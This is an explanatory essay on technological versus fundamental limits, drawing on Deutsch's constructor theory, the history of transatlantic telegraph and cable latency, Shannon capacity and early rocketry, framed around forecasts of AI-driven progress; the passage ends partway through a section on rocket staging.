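# Technological and fundamental limits, and what they imply for forecasts of AI-driven progress

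## What makes a limit technological or fundamental?

A technological limit is a bound on what people can do with the methods, materials, knowledge and resources of a given time. A fundamental limit is a bound that follows from the laws of nature or from mathematics, regardless of technology. In 1800 a message from London to New York took weeks because it went by ship, a technological limit that telegraph cables later removed. No message has ever travelled faster than light, and if the theory of relativity is right, none ever will. People easily mistake one kind of limit for the other because, while either holds, every attempt to exceed it fails. A reclassification is the discovery that a limit thought to be fundamental is technological, or the reverse.

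The distinction matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because a machine far better than people at research and engineering might quickly remove many technological limits but would remove no fundamental ones. How much it could change therefore depends on which present obstacles are technological and which are fundamental.

### Where limits come from

Some limits come from logic and mathematics. For example, nobody will find a largest prime number, because there is none. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *Constructor Theory* (2012) that proof and computation are physical processes. In his view, different laws of physics would let machines compute different functions, though they would not change which mathematical statements are true. If he is right, some bounds that look purely mathematical, such as those on computers, depend partly on the laws of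 physics, but they are fundamental either way.

Other limits come directly from the laws of nature. Deutsch illustrates these with a perpetual motion machine. One true explanation of why it fails is that a certain axle exerts too little torque on a wheel. Another is that the machine would violate a conservation law. An inventor who knows only the first explanation may spend years fitting better axles, whereas the conservation law rules out every version of the machine.

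The weak axle is a limit of one design. An engineer may correctly calculate from physics that a given kind of device, under given conditions, cannot do better than some figure. Such a design limit is still technological, because it may not apply to a different device.

Limits set by resources and cost often turn out to depend on a particular design. Berry (2011), reviewing Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, retells a story from the 1970s, when colour television was becoming popular. The red phosphor in the screens needed europium, a rare element, and a friend of Deutsch's argued that society would split into those who could afford it and those who could not. The worry was reasonable for the screens of the day, but the friend had not allowed for other kinds of colour display, such as liquid crystals.

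Legal and customary limits differ from all of these. A car that can do 200 km/h must keep to 50 in town, and lifting that limit requires a change in the law, not new technology. Conversely, a society may acquire a capability and then decline to use it.

### Why "impossible" needs a task

Water in an open pot at sea level stops warming at about 100 °C, however high the flame. It boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure around it, and any extra heat then goes into making steam. A pressure cooker traps the steam, which raises the pressure inside to about twice that of the atmosphere and keeps the water liquid up to about 120 °C. The 100 °C figure is therefore a design limit, correct for a vessel open to the air at sea level. The claim that liquid water cannot get hotter leaves out the pressure, and arguments for impossibility often go wrong through an unstated premise like this. A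 higher limit holds for every vessel, because above about 374 °C the difference between liquid water and steam disappears at any pressure.

The word "impossible" has no definite meaning until someone has stated the task, including its means, budget and deadline. By Deutsch's definition, a task must list every input and output, including the energy source and the waste. A machine plugged into the wall is not a perpetual motion machine, because its power supply counts as an input. A machine that stops when its battery runs down cannot perform its task indefinitely, but the same machine without the battery may perform a related task in which a charged battery is one of the inputs.

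His best example is turning hydrogen into gold. Take a mass *m* of hydrogen, ask for at least a mass *M* of gold, and allow at most an energy *E*. By relativity the task is impossible whenever

*E* < (*M* − *m*)*c*²,

where *c* is the speed of light, because any missing mass has to come from energy. Making a kilogram of gold from half a kilogram of hydrogen would thus take at least 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly the electricity that one large nuclear reactor delivers in a year. Deutsch presumes that no real device could come close to this minimum. The method he sketches turns spare energy into pairs of particles and antiparticles and throws the antiparticles away, so it would pay for the new matter about twice over. With plenty of hydrogen and little energy, a better plan is to fuse some of the hydrogen and use the energy released to run the accelerator that makes the gold. For a fixed amount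 of gold one can draw a line through all the combinations of hydrogen and energy that just suffice. On one side of the line the task is possible and on the other it is not, and the same line is a graph of what the job costs in energy. "Can anyone make gold from hydrogen?" has no single answer, while the question with the quantities filled in has one.

With tasks stated like this, it becomes possible to say exactly what new technology can do. Call everything that can be done with a given technology, budget and time the feasible set. Write *F*(*K*, *B*, *t*) for the feasible set of people who have knowledge and equipment *K*, a budget *B* and a time *t*, and write *P*(*B*, *t*) for everything that physics allows within the same budget and time. Then

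*F*(*K*, *B*, *t*) ⊆ *P*(*B*, *t*).

Improving *K* can enlarge *F* towards *P* but never beyond it, because *P* does not depend on *K*. A larger budget or a later deadline can enlarge both sets. That *F* lies within *P* is nearly a truism, since the laws of nature must allow anything that somebody has done. The boundary of *P* is uncertain, however, and people have often put it in the wrong place. When a machine thought to be impossible works, it shows that someone had drawn the boundary too narrowly, not that *P* has grown.

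### Deutsch's dichotomy

In a passage of *The Beginning of Infinity* that the blog post *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes at length, Deutsch claims that any transformation of physical objects, "in a given time with given resources", is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. He divides all conceivable transformations into three kinds. Some, such as faster-than-light communication, never happen because the laws of nature forbid them. Some happen unaided, as when stars form out of hydrogen. Others, such as turning raw materials into a radio telescope, happen only where the knowledge of how to do it is present.

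He argues for it by contradiction. If the laws of nature allowed a transformation that no technology could ever bring about, no matter what anyone knew, that impossibility would be a testable regularity in nature. Regularities in nature have explanations, and the explanation of this one would itself be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that the laws allow it.

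The argument depends on the premise that every regularity has an explanation. Someone who believes in brute facts, which have no explanation, can reject that premise. Deutsch (2012), in a conversation also titled *Constructor Theory*, concedes that the conclusion is counterintuitive, that he finds himself "grasping for a third possibility", and that his wider theory, which assumes the dichotomy from the start, fails if there is one.

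Constructor theory is a proposal to restate physics in terms of which transformations can be caused and which cannot. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to do so again. A catalyst is close to one, and so, more roughly, is a factory. A task pairs each permitted starting state with the end states that count as success. Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could retain its ability to do so. The definition leaves out perfection because every real device makes errors and wears out.

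This is a stricter requirement than physics allowing something to happen. Deutsch remarks that the parts of a car would assemble themselves without a factory, at some minute rate, through the random jostling of molecules, but nobody could rely on this. In *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics*, Marletto (2017) calls a process permitted if it can occur spontaneously from some starting condition, and a task possible only if the laws allow ever better approximations to a device that does it repeatedly. Her example is James Joule's experiment, in which a falling weight turns a stirrer and warms some water. A machine can do this repeatedly, but no machine can cool the water and use the heat to lift the weight back up with no other effect, even though the known laws of motion for the molecules work equally well in either direction of time.

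Deutsch adds that a task counts as impossible if it requires a device that nobody could ever build from naturally occurring materials, even if the device could go on existing once it was there. He calls a mere shortage of knowledge or wealth a parochial obstacle, which leaves the task possible. This fits the passage in his book, though the same shortage can be classified either way, depending on how the task is defined. If the energy budget is part of the task, as with the gold, too small a budget makes the task impossible by a law of nature. If the task is only "turn hydrogen into gold", a laboratory that cannot afford the electricity faces a parochial obstacle.

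Constructor theory's value as physics is still uncertain. Deutsch says that its principles may be false. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, the physicist Sean Carroll says that he has talked to both Deutsch and Marletto and still does not know how useful the theory will be. Its definition of a possible task is useful even to a reader who doubts the rest of the theory.

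### From "can" to "will"

Deutsch's dichotomy concerns what can be done, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture concerns what will be done. The conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

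Bostrom's reason is that the order of research matters less than it seems. Funding one field rather than another may speed up or delay a capability. But as long as research in general continues, he expects neglected capabilities to arrive anyway, either indirectly or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physics but so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort would not reach it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere. Someone who expects research to stop could also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met. The conjecture is also limited to "important basic" capabilities. The summary on the EA Forum's *Technological completion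 conjecture* page omits this qualifier and makes the much bolder claim that all technological capabilities physics allows will eventually arrive.

Bostrom and Deutsch come closest to disagreeing about technology that the laws of physics allow but that is forever too hard to develop. Deutsch's dichotomy alone does not exclude such technology, because "achievable given the right knowledge" is true even of a machine whose design nobody ever finds. To exclude it, Deutsch needs a further claim, which he makes in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. He says that only the laws of physics can put an insuperable obstacle in the way of creating knowledge. Even this would show only that someone could find the design, not that anyone will.

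### Cost, dates and doubtful laws

Neither claim helps a planner estimate what anything will cost or when it will arrive, and a possible task may still be ruinously expensive. In the interview with Carroll, Deutsch calls the finite speed and memory of computers "trivial restrictions", because a little more of each would let the machine run whatever program one had in mind. That is fair in a theory of what computers can do in principle, but these restrictions may be all that stops someone with one computer and a deadline from finishing on time. Some readers have suspected that the dichotomy is empty. The newsletter post *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* addresses the complaint that it amounts to saying we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it, and replies that its content is the claim that there are no barriers to knowledge.

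Deutsch would probably reply on time and money as he does in the ninth chapter of his book. In *The Principle of Optimism*, he treats both as part of the problem: either physics forbids removing an evil in the given time with the available resources, or there is a way to do it. He also defines wealth as the repertoire of physical transformations one can cause, so a shortage of wealth is largely a shortage of knowledge. He denies that being hard makes a problem unlikely to be solved. When John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, nobody could have worked out the probability of success, because it depended on solutions not yet found to problems not yet known. Deutsch thinks it was still rational to expect success.

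This answers the charge of emptiness better than it helps a planner. It may well be possible to cure some disease within a year, in the sense that a doctor who already knew how could do it in that time, but finding out how might take forty years. Deutsch's formula seems to count the time needed to do something but not the time needed to learn how, which leaves out most of what a technology forecaster wants to know. He also holds that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge.

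The other difficulty is that the list of laws may be wrong, so any judgment that something is forbidden or allowed is provisional. Deutsch can hardly object, since he is a fallibilist. Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019) explains that he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that certainty is out of reach and that knowledge grows by conjecture and refutation. Berry, also a physicist, expects that experiments will one day force physicists to replace quantum mechanics, the deepest theory they now have.

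Deutsch would presumably say that the dichotomy is about the true laws, so an error in the list only puts some task on the wrong side of the line. He would add that doubt alone is not a reason to move the task. In his view, "Perhaps energy is not conserved" is a research proposal, not an explanation. He points to the 1920s, when measurements of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, seemed to show energy vanishing from atomic nuclei. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an undetected particle was carrying it off. His guess soon accounted for other observations too, and physicists kept energy conservation. But other experiments on beta decay led them to abandon parity invariance, the principle that the laws of physics do not distinguish left from right.

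Some fundamental limits deserve more confidence than others. Energy conservation has survived a serious challenge, and it constrains undiscovered laws as well as known ones. A bound that follows from energy conservation alone is much more likely to hold than one that also depends on a particular theory of how some material behaves.

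## How did technology overcome the limits of distance?

In the 1820s a letter from London to New York usually took five or six weeks, because sailing ships had to work westward against the prevailing winds. In 1838 the steamship *Great Western* made its first crossing, from Bristol, in 15 days. By the 1850s urgent news from England took about ten days by steamship, according to Bruce Hunt's *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*. A ship could save a day or two by stopping at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and sending its messages ahead by telegraph. Today a short message gets from London to New York in about 30 milliseconds.

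How long a message takes depends on two things, the delay before its first part arrives and the rate at which the rest follows:

total time = delay + (length of message ÷ rate).

A steamer carrying a million letters moved a lot of information for each day of its voyage, but every letter took a long time to arrive. The early telegraph delivered messages much sooner, though it could send far less information in a day.

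### Thomson's law of squares

An undersea cable of the 1850s was a copper wire insulated with gutta-percha, a rubbery tree sap, and surrounded by sea water. The wire and the water stored electric charge across the insulation. The sender had to charge the whole length of the cable before the current could build up at the far end, and the charge for each stretch had to pass through the resistance of all the wire before it. A sharp pulse therefore came out late and smeared, and ran into the next one. Telegraph engineers called this retardation.

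William Thomson, a Glasgow professor who later became Lord Kelvin, worked out the theory in 1854 in correspondence with the physicist George Stokes. The Royal Society's record of Thomson's *Unpublished extract of a letter, 'On the theory of the electric telegraph'* notes that the Society declined to publish the paper in full and printed only an abstract. In modern notation, if *R* is the resistance of each kilometre of cable and *C* its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the voltage *V* at distance *x* and time *t* obeys

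∂²*V*/∂*x*² = *RC* ∂*V*/∂*t*.

The same equation describes heat spreading along a metal bar. In a cable, it implies that the time the current takes to reach a given fraction of its final strength is proportional to *RC* times the square of the cable's length, where *R* and *C* are the resistance and capacitance per unit length. Doubling the cable's length doubles both its total resistance and its total capacitance, so the delay quadruples.

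In 1855 Thomson used this law of squares to forecast the speed of an Atlantic cable. A 300-mile cable under the Black Sea carried no more than five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long, so he expected 36 times the retardation, or about one word every seven minutes. He saw only one remedy, a cable six times as thick. Scaling up the wire and its insulation together leaves the capacitance of each mile unchanged and divides the resistance by 36, but takes 36 times as much copper and gutta-percha. A cable as slow as the law implied could not have carried enough traffic to pay for itself (Europhysics News, 2004).

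Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments with money from one of the cable's promoters, called Thomson's law "a fiction of the schools". He had measured delays of 0.08 seconds through 83 miles of wire, 0.79 seconds through 498 miles and 1.42 seconds through 1,020 miles. Between the last two, the length and the delay both roughly doubled, but under Thomson's law the delay should have quadrupled. Whitehouse also found that increasing the length from 500 miles to a little over 1,000 reduced the number of distinct pulses he could send in a given time from 350 to 270. By his reading of the law, it should have fallen below 90. When he sent the current through three wires at once, which he regarded as equivalent to one thick wire, the delay increased.

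Thomson replied that the results depended on how the sender applied the current and how the receiver detected it, and that Whitehouse had applied the simple law where the full theory was needed. Three separately insulated wires were also not equivalent to one thick wire. Together they have a third of the resistance of one of them but about three times the capacitance, so *RC* hardly changes. Thomson suspected that the extra delay came from the battery running down faster.

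Thomson also withdrew his own forecast. Using new measurements by the German physicist Wilhelm Weber, he calculated that the Black Sea line could have carried about 100 words a minute, twenty times what its operators achieved with badly chosen and badly adjusted instruments. He now thought that an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry a letter every 3.5 seconds, or 200 messages of 20 words a day. The law of squares still held, but Thomson had scaled down from the Black Sea cable's actual speed, wrongly assuming that it was already as fast as physics allowed.

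### The cables of 1858 and 1866

The Atlantic Telegraph Company chose a thin cable, with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile. Cost and haste influenced the choice more than theory did, because the American businessman Cyrus Field had promised investors a working cable by the summer of 1857. Whitehouse, by then the company's electrician, maintained that thin wires carried signals faster than thick ones, and Michael Faraday, the leading electrical authority of the day, mistakenly agreed. In 1857, Thomson discovered that copper from one manufacturer conducted nearly twice as well as copper from another. By then, the company had 2,500 miles of cable made from untested wire.

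After five failed attempts, two ships completed the cable on 5 August 1858. Whitehouse's receiving relays were almost useless, and the longest whole word they recorded in Ireland was "be". The operators there switched to Thomson's mirror galvanometer, in which a tiny mirror attached to a magnet reflects a spot of light onto a scale, so that even a weak current moves the spot visibly.

According to Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took sixteen and a half hours to get through and his 143-word reply took ten, compared with perhaps twelve days by inland telegraph and fast steamer. Hunt explains that the actual sending of the Queen's message took far less time, but it was interrupted because Whitehouse had sent men to lift the cable in the harbour and look for a fault. The cable had stopped working by early September.

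The cable's poor performance is weak evidence for the law of squares, since faulty insulation and unsuitable instruments would have slowed it anyway, and high-voltage pulses from Whitehouse's equipment probably made the faults worse. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin reported much cleaner evidence in *Experimental Researches on the Transmission of Electric Signals Through Submarine Cables* (1862). Using 2,168 nautical miles of the Red Sea cable coiled in a tank, he pressed a key at one end and watched a galvanometer at the other. Its spot of light stayed still for a moment, moved quickly along the scale and then slowed, taking fifty seconds to reach its final position. Using half the battery made the current weaker but did not change the timing.

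Jenkin then sent regular dots. He could see them at 56 a minute through 1,802 nautical miles of cable, but at 66 a minute the receiver showed only a steady current. Through 2,192 nautical miles, he could see them at 40 a minute, but they vanished above 50. By the law of squares, the longer cable should be slower by a factor of about 1.5, and the highest speeds at which he reported visible dots differ by a factor of 1.4.

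Jenkin concluded that every submarine cable has a maximum signalling speed that "cannot be exceeded by any ingenious contrivance". The practical limit was much lower, because successive signals overlapped. To keep ordinary Morse legible over about 2,200 nautical miles of the cable he tested, an operator would have had to send fewer than ten dots a minute. Better-shaped signals could raise the practical limit some of the way towards the maximum. Jenkin was right that any given cable has a maximum speed, but he experimented on only one cable, so his results could not show how high the maximum might be for a different kind.

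The Atlantic cable of 1866 had nearly three times as much copper per mile as that of 1858. It carried about eight words a minute, so a 20-word message took two and a half minutes, and it kept working. *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures how far each advance jumped ahead of the earlier trend. For a message of 140 characters, the 1858 cable equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous pace, and the 1866 cable another 1,335. These figures are rough because the group says it has not thoroughly vetted its data. Any jump also looks enormous after a long period of slow improvement. Still, nobody could have predicted the cable by extending the trend in ship speeds.

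### Heaviside's condition

Thomson's equation leaves out inductance, the tendency of a current to resist any change in its strength, much as a heavy object resists a change in its speed. On a long cable carrying a few slow pulses a second, resistance matters so much more that the omission does no harm. At the higher frequencies of speech it does matter. Ling (2025), in *The History of the Telegrapher's Equations*, notes that people usually credit the fuller theory to Oliver Heaviside, an English former telegraph operator, in 1876, though others had already taken the first steps. In modern form it consists of two equations for the voltage *V* and the current *I*:

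∂*V*/∂*x* = −(*RI* + *L* ∂*I*/∂*t*)

∂*I*/∂*x* = −(*GV* + *C* ∂*V*/∂*t*).

Here *R* is the resistance of the wire, *L* its inductance, *G* the leakage through the insulation and *C* the capacitance, all per kilometre. If *L* and *G* are zero, the two equations combine into Thomson's, so the law of squares holds only when inductance and leakage are negligible.

Heaviside found that a line transmits signals without distortion if

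*R*/*L* = *G*/*C*.

To see why, treat the signal as a sum of pure tones. What a kilometre of line does to a tone of angular frequency *ω* (its frequency times 2π) depends on the quantity

√[(*R* + i*ωL*)(*G* + i*ωC*)],

whose real part gives the weakening and whose imaginary part gives the shift in timing. When Heaviside's condition holds, the quantity simplifies to √(*RG*) + i*ω*√(*LC*). Every tone then weakens by the same fraction per kilometre, and every tone travels at the same speed, 1/√(*LC*). A pulse arrives fainter but with its shape intact, and doubling the length of the line only doubles the delay.

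On real cables, *R*/*L* was far larger than *G*/*C*. Engineers could bring the two ratios closer by using more copper, which was expensive, or by letting the insulation leak, which weakened the signal. Heaviside recommended adding inductance, and in 1887 he suggested placing coils at intervals along the line to do this.

George Campbell, an engineer at the American telephone company AT&T, built such loading coils at the turn of the century, and Michael Pupin of Columbia University worked on the same problem at about the same time. Pestrikov and Yermolov (2019) report that Campbell showed a line with coils could carry clear speech twice as far as one without them. Wrapping the conductor of an undersea cable in magnetic material had a similar effect. In 1924 Western Union laid a telegraph cable from New York to the Azores with its conductor wrapped in permalloy, a highly magnetic alloy, and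 it carried several times as many letters a minute as an ordinary cable of similar size. Both methods added inductance, which Jenkin's experiments had never tested.

Amplifiers offered another way round the law of squares. If they divide a cable into *n* equal sections, each section has 1/*n*² of the original retardation, so the total falls to 1/*n* of the original. The first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, had about fifty amplifiers in each direction. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable went into service in 1988. Thomson's equation does not apply to it, because it carried pulses of light in glass.

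### Shannon's formula and the telephone modem

Jenkin had measured the ceiling for one cable. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed how to calculate it for any channel of a given width with random noise of a given strength. In

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

*C* now stands for capacity in bits per second, *B* for the range of frequencies the channel passes, in hertz, *S* for signal power and *N* for noise power. A good enough code can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below this capacity, but no code can do so above it.

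An ordinary telephone channel is about 3,100 hertz wide, and on a good line the signal is about 35 decibels stronger than the noise. Ten decibels is a factor of ten in power, so 35 decibels is a factor of 10^3.5, or about 3,160. The base-2 logarithm of one plus that ratio is about 11.6, and multiplying by 3,100 gives a limit of roughly 36,000 bits per second. In the mid-1990s the best modems, the devices that sent computer data over telephone lines, reached 33,600 bits per second, so they seemed to have almost no room left to improve.

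Within a few years people were buying modems rated at 56,000 bits per second. By Shannon's formula, a line with 3,100 hertz of bandwidth would need a signal about 54 decibels above the noise to carry data at that rate, and nobody had made the telephone wires that quiet. The designers had noticed that most of the noise came from rounding errors in the telephone exchanges, which by then converted each call into digital form by measuring the voltage 8,000 times a second and rounding each measurement to one of 256 levels.

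An internet provider with a digital connection to the network could avoid that step. Its equipment chose the levels directly, the exchange nearest the customer turned them into voltages, and the customer's modem identified the level from each voltage. With 128 usable levels, each sample carried seven bits, so 8,000 samples a second carried 56,000 bits a second. In the other direction, the exchange still had to round the customer's signal, so uploads at first stayed at 33,600 bits a second. In the United States, a legal limit on signal power held downloads to about 53,000 bits a second, slightly below the technical limit.

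Digital subscriber lines (DSL) increased the other quantity in the formula, the width of the channel. Filters in the telephone network had limited it to 3,100 hertz, but the copper pair running to a house could carry much higher frequencies. DSL equipment at the exchange separated these from the telephone call before they reached the filters. Early versions used frequencies up to about 1.1 million hertz. With a 35-decibel signal-to-noise ratio across that whole range, the capacity would be nearly 13 million bits per second. Real lines were slower because high frequencies fade quickly along copper, but short ones reached about 8 million. On some long lines, technicians first had to remove the loading coils, which had improved speech by adding inductance but blocked frequencies much above those of speech.

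The figure of 36,000 bits per second was a design limit, correct for a channel with a particular bandwidth and noise level. Engineers exceeded it by changing both, without violating Shannon's theorem. Chip makers similarly got past a limit from optics by changing the quantities in its formula. Adding cables also raises the total rate, since two channels can carry twice as much as one, but it doesn't make the first bit arrive sooner.

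### The speed of light

The speed of light in a vacuum, the limit that relativity sets for any message, is about 299,800 kilometres per second. Quantum entanglement, which links the results of measurements made far apart, offers no way round this limit, because neither party can use it alone to send a message. The shortest route over the Earth's surface from London to New York is about 5,570 kilometres. That gives the following one-way times:

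| Route and means | One-way time |
|---|---|
| Steamship, 1850s | about 10 days |
| Hibernia Express fibre cable, 2015 | about 29.5 ms |
| Glass fibre along the shortest surface route | about 27.4 ms |
| Hollow-core fibre along the same route | about 18.6 ms |
| Vacuum along the same route | about 18.6 ms |
| Vacuum in a straight line through the Earth | about 18.0 ms |

Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 203,000 kilometres per second, about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, according to The Broadcast Bridge's *Trans-Atlantic Network Latency Reduced*. The article also reports that the Hibernia Express cable follows a shorter route that planners had once thought too risky. Lightwave's *Equinix offers access to Hibernia Express transatlantic submarine cable* gives a round trip of less than 58.95 ms between data centres near the two cities, and the 29.5 ms in the table is half of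 that.

The undersea part of Hibernia Express has almost no delay left to remove. Hibernia Networks gives its length as 4,600 kilometres in *Hibernia Express Transatlantic Cable Route Connects New York to London*. Light in fibre would travel that distance and back in about 45 ms. Converge Digest reports a tested time of 44.92 ms, which matches to within the rounding of the length. To save more time, the company looked for better routes on land. Even if a later cable of ordinary glass followed the shortest possible path, it could beat Hibernia Express by only about 2 ms each way.

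Sending signals faster than light travels in glass requires a different medium. When Hibernia announced its plans for a transatlantic cable, engineers discussed them in a mailing-list thread, *A New TransAtlantic Cable System* (2010). Heath Jones multiplied the time light would take in a vacuum by 1.5, roughly the factor by which glass slows it, and got a minimum round trip of 55.9 ms. Valdis Kletnieks replied that his first thought was that the company had "found a way to cheat on the 1.5".

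Hollow-core fibre guides light down a channel filled with air or another gas, where it travels at more than 99% of its speed in a vacuum. For years such fibre lost too much light to be useful over long distances, but in 2025 researchers at the University of Southampton and Microsoft reported losses below 0.1 decibels per kilometre, less than in the best conventional glass. Operators have so far used it mainly on short land routes. An Atlantic cable made of it could cut the one-way delay by nearly 9 ms compared with the best possible glass cable. Satellites in low orbit that pass laser light to one another can also beat glass in principle. Including the trip up and down, light would take a little over 20 ms to cross the Atlantic this way, not counting equipment delays.

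A steamship of the 1850s took more than 40 million times as long to cross the Atlantic as light would in a vacuum. A signal through the Hibernia Express cable takes about 1.6 times as long as light would. Because this remaining ratio, the headroom, is so small, no invention can again speed up the crossing as much as the telegraph did.

The 18.6 ms figure assumes a route over the surface. A straight line through the Earth is about 5,390 kilometres long, and neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, could follow it at very nearly the speed of light, saving 0.6 ms. In 2012 physicists at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, used a neutrino beam to send a single word through 240 metres of rock, at about a tenth of a bit per second. At that rate a five-bit letter takes 50 seconds. Better equipment might improve the rate, but a message from London to New York would still take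 at least 18 ms by any route, and a round trip at least 36 ms.

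## How were apparent limits on energy overcome?

Lifting a spacecraft off the Earth or running a factory takes far more energy than sending a telegraph signal, and experts have sometimes concluded that too little energy was available for such purposes. Those who dismissed space travel on these grounds had counted the energy incorrectly. The argument against nuclear power was sound for the only method then known, but physicists found another. Heat engines do face a fundamental limit on efficiency, but that limit rises with the engine's operating temperature, and engineers learned to build hotter engines.

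### Bickerton's argument against reaching the Moon

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a retired chemistry professor, called the idea of shooting at the Moon foolish and tried to prove it. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted his argument in a 1962 chapter, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). A projectile must travel at 7 miles (about 11.2 kilometres) a second to escape the Earth's gravity, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of kinetic energy. Nitroglycerine, which Bickerton called "our most violent explosive", releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. He argued that even with nothing to carry, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, so the proposal "appears to be basically impossible".

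The figures are about right, but the argument tacitly assumes that the explosive itself must escape. As Clarke replied, the fuel can burn close to the Earth and stay there, so long as it passes its energy to the payload. Bickerton's numbers show only that each kilogram of payload needs at least ten kilograms of nitroglycerine. Clarke added that nitroglycerine was a poor choice, because kerosene and liquid oxygen hold much more energy for their weight.

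The blog's editor thinks Bickerton was discussing a gun rather than a rocket, but Bickerton's argument fails for guns too. In some laboratory guns, a powder charge compresses hydrogen, which then drives a small pellet to more than 7 kilometres a second. At that speed, each gram of the pellet has nearly 6,000 calories of kinetic energy, about four times what a gram of nitroglycerine releases.

In 1935, after Bickerton's death, the New Zealand newspaper columnist Kickshaws repeated his calorie figures in *Random Notes* without naming him, and concluded that a shot at the Moon would have to wait for an explosive about 50 times more powerful than any known. Anyone who believed this would have looked for a better explosive, even though existing fuels were already good enough.

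### The rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy (often spelled Tsiolkovsky), a Russian schoolteacher, had done the calculation correctly more than twenty years earlier. Tsiolkovskiy (1903), in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, began by rejecting guns because of the acceleration, not for lack of energy. He imagined a barrel 300 metres tall that could fire a projectile to a height of 300 kilometres. During the shot, everything inside the projectile would press down with 1,001 times its normal weight. If the projectile left the same barrel at escape speed, its contents would press down with over 21,000 times their normal weight.

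A rocket can accelerate gently because it carries its fuel and burns it gradually. Suppose that a rocket of mass *m* expels a little gas backwards at a speed *u* relative to itself. The rocket's mass changes by a small negative amount d*m*, and its speed rises by d*v*. Since total momentum stays the same,

*m* d*v* = −*u* d*m*.

Adding up these small gains while the mass falls from *m*₀ at the start to *m*₁ at the end gives the rocket equation,

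*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rocket can therefore go faster than its own exhaust, and in principle it can reach any speed well below that of light if it starts with enough fuel. The price rises steeply, though. Turning the equation round gives *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(*v*/*u*), so doubling the final speed squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass.

If all 1,500 calories per gram of Bickerton's explosive went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 3.54 kilometres a second. To reach 11.2 kilometres a second, a rocket would then need a starting mass about 24 times its final mass, or about 23 kilograms of explosive for each kilogram that escapes. This is more than the ten kilograms from the energy figures alone because the exhaust carries off over half of the energy. Tsiolkovskiy calculated the rocket's share of the energy for different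 amounts of fuel and found that it peaks at 65 per cent, when the fuel weighs four times as much as the rest of the rocket. When the fuel weighs 23 times as much as the rest, the share is about 44 per cent.

A real engine does worse, because some of the heat never becomes motion. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, the American physicist Robert Goddard (1919) reported that his early calculations had led him to expect an efficiency of about 50 per cent. At that efficiency, the exhaust from Bickerton's explosive would leave at only 2.5 kilometres a second, and the mass ratio would rise from 24 to nearly 90.

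Tsiolkovskiy proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen instead. He put their exhaust speed at 5.7 kilometres a second, and calculated that a rocket carrying six times its own mass in fuel could nearly escape Earth's gravity. He admitted that his energy figure was somewhat exaggerated. Modern hydrogen engines reach about 4.5 kilometres a second, which raises the ratio of fuelled to empty mass needed for escape from about 7 to 12.

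Gravity adds to the cost. If the engine alone would give the rocket an acceleration *p*, and gravity pulls it back with an acceleration *g*, a rocket climbing straight up reaches only

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁) × (1 − *g*/*p*).

When *p* equals *g*, the rocket hovers until its fuel runs out and then falls. A powerful engine wastes less fuel holding the rocket up, but a rocket that goes too fast in the lower atmosphere loses energy to air resistance. Goddard chose the speed at each height to make the starting mass as small as possible, according to a Scientific American article defending his plan for a Moon rocket. The rocket would stay below 2,000 feet a second for the first twenty miles, where the air is thickest.

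The mass a rocket needs at take-off grows exponentially with the speed it has to gain, so a modest error in the assumed flight plan can produce an absurd result. Clarke also describes a 1941 paper by the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated that a return trip to the Moon would take a million tons at take-off for each pound of payload. Clarke put the correct figure at about one ton per pound for the rockets of the early 1960s. He found no error in Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would spend most of its fuel fighting gravity. By the simple rocket equation, the millionfold difference in mass here corresponds to less than a threefold difference in the speed the rocket has to gain.

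### Why rockets have stages

So far the calculation has left out the weight of tanks and engines. Suppose they weigh a tenth as much as the fuel. A rocket with no payload then starts with 11 times its final mass. With an exhaust speed of 3.54 kilometres a second, it reaches 8.5 kilometres a second, well short of escape speed. A bigger rocket does no better, because the weight of its tanks and engines grows in proportion to its fuel. A single-stage rocket built this way and burning this fuel therefore cannot reach escape speed.

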